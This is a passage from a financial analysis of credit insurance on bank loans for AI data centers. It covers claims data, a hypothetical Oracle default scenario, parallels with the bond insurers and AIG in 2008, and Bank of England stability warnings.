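These sources overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. They also come from people with an interest in the result. The consulting firm A2Z Risk Services collects the annual figures for three trade bodies that represent insurers and brokers. It counts claims for which the insurer "was contractually required to accept liability", so a claim that an insurer rejected as outside the policy might not appear.

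Banks also told IACPM that insurers had paid 100 percent of their claims in 2023 and 2024, although IACPM did not verify this. Banks want regulators to give more credit for insurance, so they have a reason to praise it. ITFA's *Credit Risk in Credit Insurance* (2024) says that ITFA commissioned and funded the nine-bank study, and calls the study a milestone in ITFA's "advocacy efforts". About 38 percent of the defaults in that study were still unresolved.

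The bias probably doesn't change the main finding. If insurers had often refused to pay, banks would have stopped buying the policies, but they bought more. In the data for 2007 to 2017, which cover the financial crisis, insurers paid more than 95 percent of the amounts claimed. ITFA also found that insurers paid no more slowly on loans that defaulted in years when many companies were failing.

Data center loans differ from the loans in these surveys mainly in size and what they have in common. The 878 claims from 2021 to 2025 averaged $3.3 million. If a bank insured 60 percent of a $900 million loan, it could claim up to $540 million after a single default, which is more than insurers owed on all 136 claims in 2025.

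Borrowers in sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 85 of those 136 claims. Across all regions, 41 claims came from the construction of railways, roads or commercial buildings. Only ten claims, worth $58 million, were for non-trade credit. That count may leave out some comparable loans, because Lloyd's counts some lending secured by assets as trade-related. Even so, the industry breakdown has no entry for data centers or data processing.

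A mining company in one country and a railway in another rarely fail for the same reason, so an insurer can pay one claim with premiums from hundreds of borrowers who are still paying. This worked well when claims across the whole market were $400 million to $1 billion a year, but would work less well if claims were much larger and the other borrowers were also in trouble. The European Banking Authority raised a similar objection to the nine-bank study, which included no case where both the borrower and its insurer failed.

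The wider industry handles larger sums. Members of the Berne Union, an association of export credit agencies, private insurers and development institutions, paid $11.1 billion in claims in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, according to the union's *Export Credit & Investment insurance*. Its *State of the Industry Report 2025 Published* attributes much of the increase to a few political events. But many of the members have government backing, which the insurers in Barclays' talks probably would not.

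### How a joint failure could unfold

Suppose OpenAI earns much less than it expected and cuts its orders for computing in 2029. Oracle loses a large part of its revenue but still owes rent on the sites it leased for OpenAI. Rating agencies downgrade Oracle to junk. Investors who would have bought long-term bonds backed by its rent demand much higher interest or refuse to buy.

Many construction loans could fall due at about that time. The New Mexico loan matures in late 2029 unless the borrower extends it, and if Oracle's other 2025 projects borrowed on similar terms, several project companies will seek new lenders at once. If they can't refinance, they could default even while Oracle keeps paying its rent.

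A hypothetical bank has $10 billion of data center loans, with half of each loan insured. Borrowers who owe 40 percent of the money default, and 60 percent of their debt is never recovered. This scenario is far worse than the Moody's averages. The total loss is $2.4 billion, split equally between the bank and its insurers. For Barclays, a $1.2 billion share would be about 1.6 percent of its Tier 1 capital at the end of 2024.

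Insurers would find this harder. The insurer from the earlier example, with a $24 million share of each of 50 loans, would face 20 defaults. If its policies pay in one sum, it would need $480 million soon after the waiting period ends. It would recover $192 million when the lenders sold the sites, perhaps years later, leaving a final loss of $288 million, equal to 24 years of premiums from all 50 policies. Reinsuring half the risk would halve the loss if the reinsurer paid.

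A global insurance group with $20 billion of capital could pay that from the capital behind its other business. A specialist insurer with $500 million would lose more than half of its capital and might have to stop selling policies. How much a bank can rely on its cover therefore depends on which insurers signed the policy and how many other banks those insurers have covered against the same tenant.

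If many data center loans failed together, insurers' investments could also lose value, because some insurers own data center bonds. Selling those bonds to pay claims would push prices down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) describes, in general terms, how banks and other investors can cause fire sales and make borrowing more expensive for everyone if they all cut their risk at once. Other data center projects would then find it harder to refinance, and more of them would default.

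The bank would also need more capital for insured loans that had not defaulted. In the example, insurers cover $3 billion of those loans. If all the insurers' ratings fell from AA- to A+, a bank with a 14 percent capital ratio would need another $126 million of capital under the standardized weights, while it was already absorbing losses.

Marcos Alvarez of the rating agency Morningstar DBRS said that when trade falters, "the hidden links across insurers' balance sheets become more visible", according to Insurance Times. He was talking about trade credit insurers, which cover mostly short-term sales, but a group that insures both sales and loans could lose on both in a downturn.

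A physical problem could also affect several loans. The insurance broker Aon warned that data centers in the same region may share power and other systems, so one disruption could cause losses across several sites and policies, according to EconoTimes' *Aon CEO Greg Case Says Data Center Clusters Could Limit Debt Access* (2026). Property insurance would cover some of those losses, but a long delay in getting power to a region might leave several borrowers unable to refinance even if no buildings were damaged.

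Defaults on 40 percent of the loans are unlikely unless a bank has lent mostly against one tenant or one AI company's demand. Google has guaranteed Anthropic's rent in Texas, so a loan to that campus shouldn't default if Anthropic runs into trouble. But the guarantee wouldn't help if investors stopped buying data center bonds, because the banks expect the loan to be repaid from the sale of those bonds.

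### The bond insurers and AIG

Banks relied on similar promises before the financial crisis. Bond insurers, whose main business was guaranteeing debt, covered large amounts of securities backed by American mortgages. ACA, one of the smaller insurers, guaranteed about $69 billion of debt with roughly $425 million of capital. S&P cut ACA's rating from A to CCC in December 2007, and banks that had bought its guarantees had to write down the value of those guarantees. The two largest bond insurers, MBIA and Ambac, lost the last of their AAA ratings in June 2008.

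Some banks gave up their cover for much less than its face value. In July 2008 Merrill Lynch accepted $500 million from the bond insurer Security Capital Assurance to cancel guarantees on about $3.7 billion of securities. Merrill evidently took the smaller sum because the insurer might have failed before paying a larger claim.

AIG was a diversified insurance group, but a subsidiary outside its regulated insurance companies had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007. Swaps on $379 billion of that debt served mainly to reduce European banks' capital requirements, and these caused little trouble. Most of the losses came from swaps on about $78 billion of complex securities, many of them backed by subprime mortgages. AIG had also put money from its securities lending business into mortgage investments, so it lost money on both the swaps and its own investments.

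AIG ran out of cash long before most of the securities it had guaranteed could default. Its contracts required it to hand over collateral when the securities' prices fell or its own credit rating dropped. Rating agencies downgraded it on 15 September 2008, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The government eventually committed about $182 billion. AIG's biggest swap counterparties were paid in full only because of the rescue.

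An ordinary credit insurance policy has no such collateral clauses. The New Mexico loan's fall to about 85 cents on the dollar would have required AIG to post cash under its old contracts, but a credit insurer owes nothing when a loan's price falls. The insurer is therefore much less likely to collapse suddenly, but the bank has no collateral if the insurer later fails.

Most insurers in this market also earn income from covering ships, buildings, accidents and many other risks, whereas ACA only guaranteed debt. The insurers limit how much they cover for each borrower and pass some of the risk to reinsurers. The sums are also far smaller, since even $5 billion of cover for Barclays would be less than 1 percent of AIG's swaps.

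These protections are weaker if many borrowers depend on one tenant and many insurers use the same reinsurers. As in 2007, a fairly small group of companies would bear losses with a common cause, and outsiders couldn't see how much risk each had taken on. AIG's shareholders and the banks it protected learned the size of its exposure only gradually, as collateral demands grew.

The resemblance to the bond insurers would be much closer if new companies started insuring data center loans and little else. A bank should be especially wary of an insurer whose survival depends on the same tenants as the loan.

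### What the Bank of England has said

In December 2025 the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called the AI sector a "particular hotspot", according to Newswav's *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot com bubble*. In a report that month, the Bank cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected large technology companies to fund about half of their own spending with outside money, mostly debt.

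In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Financial Policy Committee also warned that lenders' increasingly complex and opaque debt structures could threaten financial stability. It cited significant risk transfers as one way losses can return to banks, and said the Prudential Regulation Authority was "testing thoroughly" any proposals that looked more complex or less robust. The committee still judged that UK banks had enough capital.

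The committee went further in November, about a month after the reports on HSBC and Barclays. The Bank of England's new *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it was tying the global financial system more closely together. Circular financing usually means that a company invests in its own customers, as when a chip maker puts money into an AI company that buys its chips. The committee thought trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others, but noted that the UK financial system had been resilient so far and that few of the year's market shocks had spread.

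The Bank's figures show how much depends on a few companies. It expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) reports that their debts and commitments, including leases and guarantees, came to just over $4 trillion. Some of that total is rent that data center borrowers need in order to repay their banks, and Oracle is one of the companies counted.

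The Bank was warning about how losses could spread, not predicting that AI companies would default. Its warnings are relevant to credit insurance, which creates another link between a bank and insurers that may have lent to the same tenants.

### Safer banks or more lending?

The case for insurance is that it divides a loss among companies that can each afford their part. David Powell of the Lloyd's Market Association has described it as a form of "inexpensive contingent capital", or money a bank can call on when a loan fails. The case against it is that banks use it to lend more. Duarte and Johnson report that European banks have long done this with the capital that insurance releases.

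The table shows the bank's loss in the severe case above, where 40 percent of the loans default with a 60 percent loss on each. In the last row, half of the insurers fail and pay only 55 cents of each dollar they owe, which matches the 45 percent loss rate that regulators assume.

| | Bank has $10 billion of loans | Bank has $20 billion of loans |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $2.4 billion | $4.8 billion |
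| Half of each loan insured, all insurers pay | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Half of each loan insured, half of the insurers fail | $1.5 billion | $2.9 billion |

A bank that insures its existing loans and then stops lending is clearly safer, even if many of its insurers fail. If it doubles its lending instead, it is no safer than before it bought the insurance, and it loses more if insurers fail. The total loss doubles to $4.8 billion, and the insurers bear much of the increase.

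The comparison slightly understates the benefits of insurance, because a bank might use the extra room to lend to wind farms or other industries, and those loans wouldn't all fail if Oracle did. The bank would also earn interest on the new loans. And if banks had no room to lend, some developers would borrow from private credit funds instead, which are harder for supervisors to monitor. But Barclays reportedly wanted the room because hyperscalers needed more money, so at least some of its new loans would probably carry the same risks.

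Insurance can also make lenders less careful, though probably not while they keep 40 or 50 percent of each loan. A bank would have much less incentive to check borrowers if it kept 10 percent, or if it hedged the uninsured part with a swap.

The objection that insurance hides who bears the loss is harder to answer. A supervisor can ask each company for its figures, but other lenders can't. A bank deciding in 2029 whether to refinance an Oracle site would want to know how much its own insurers stood to lose if Oracle failed, and it would have to rely on what those insurers chose to tell it.
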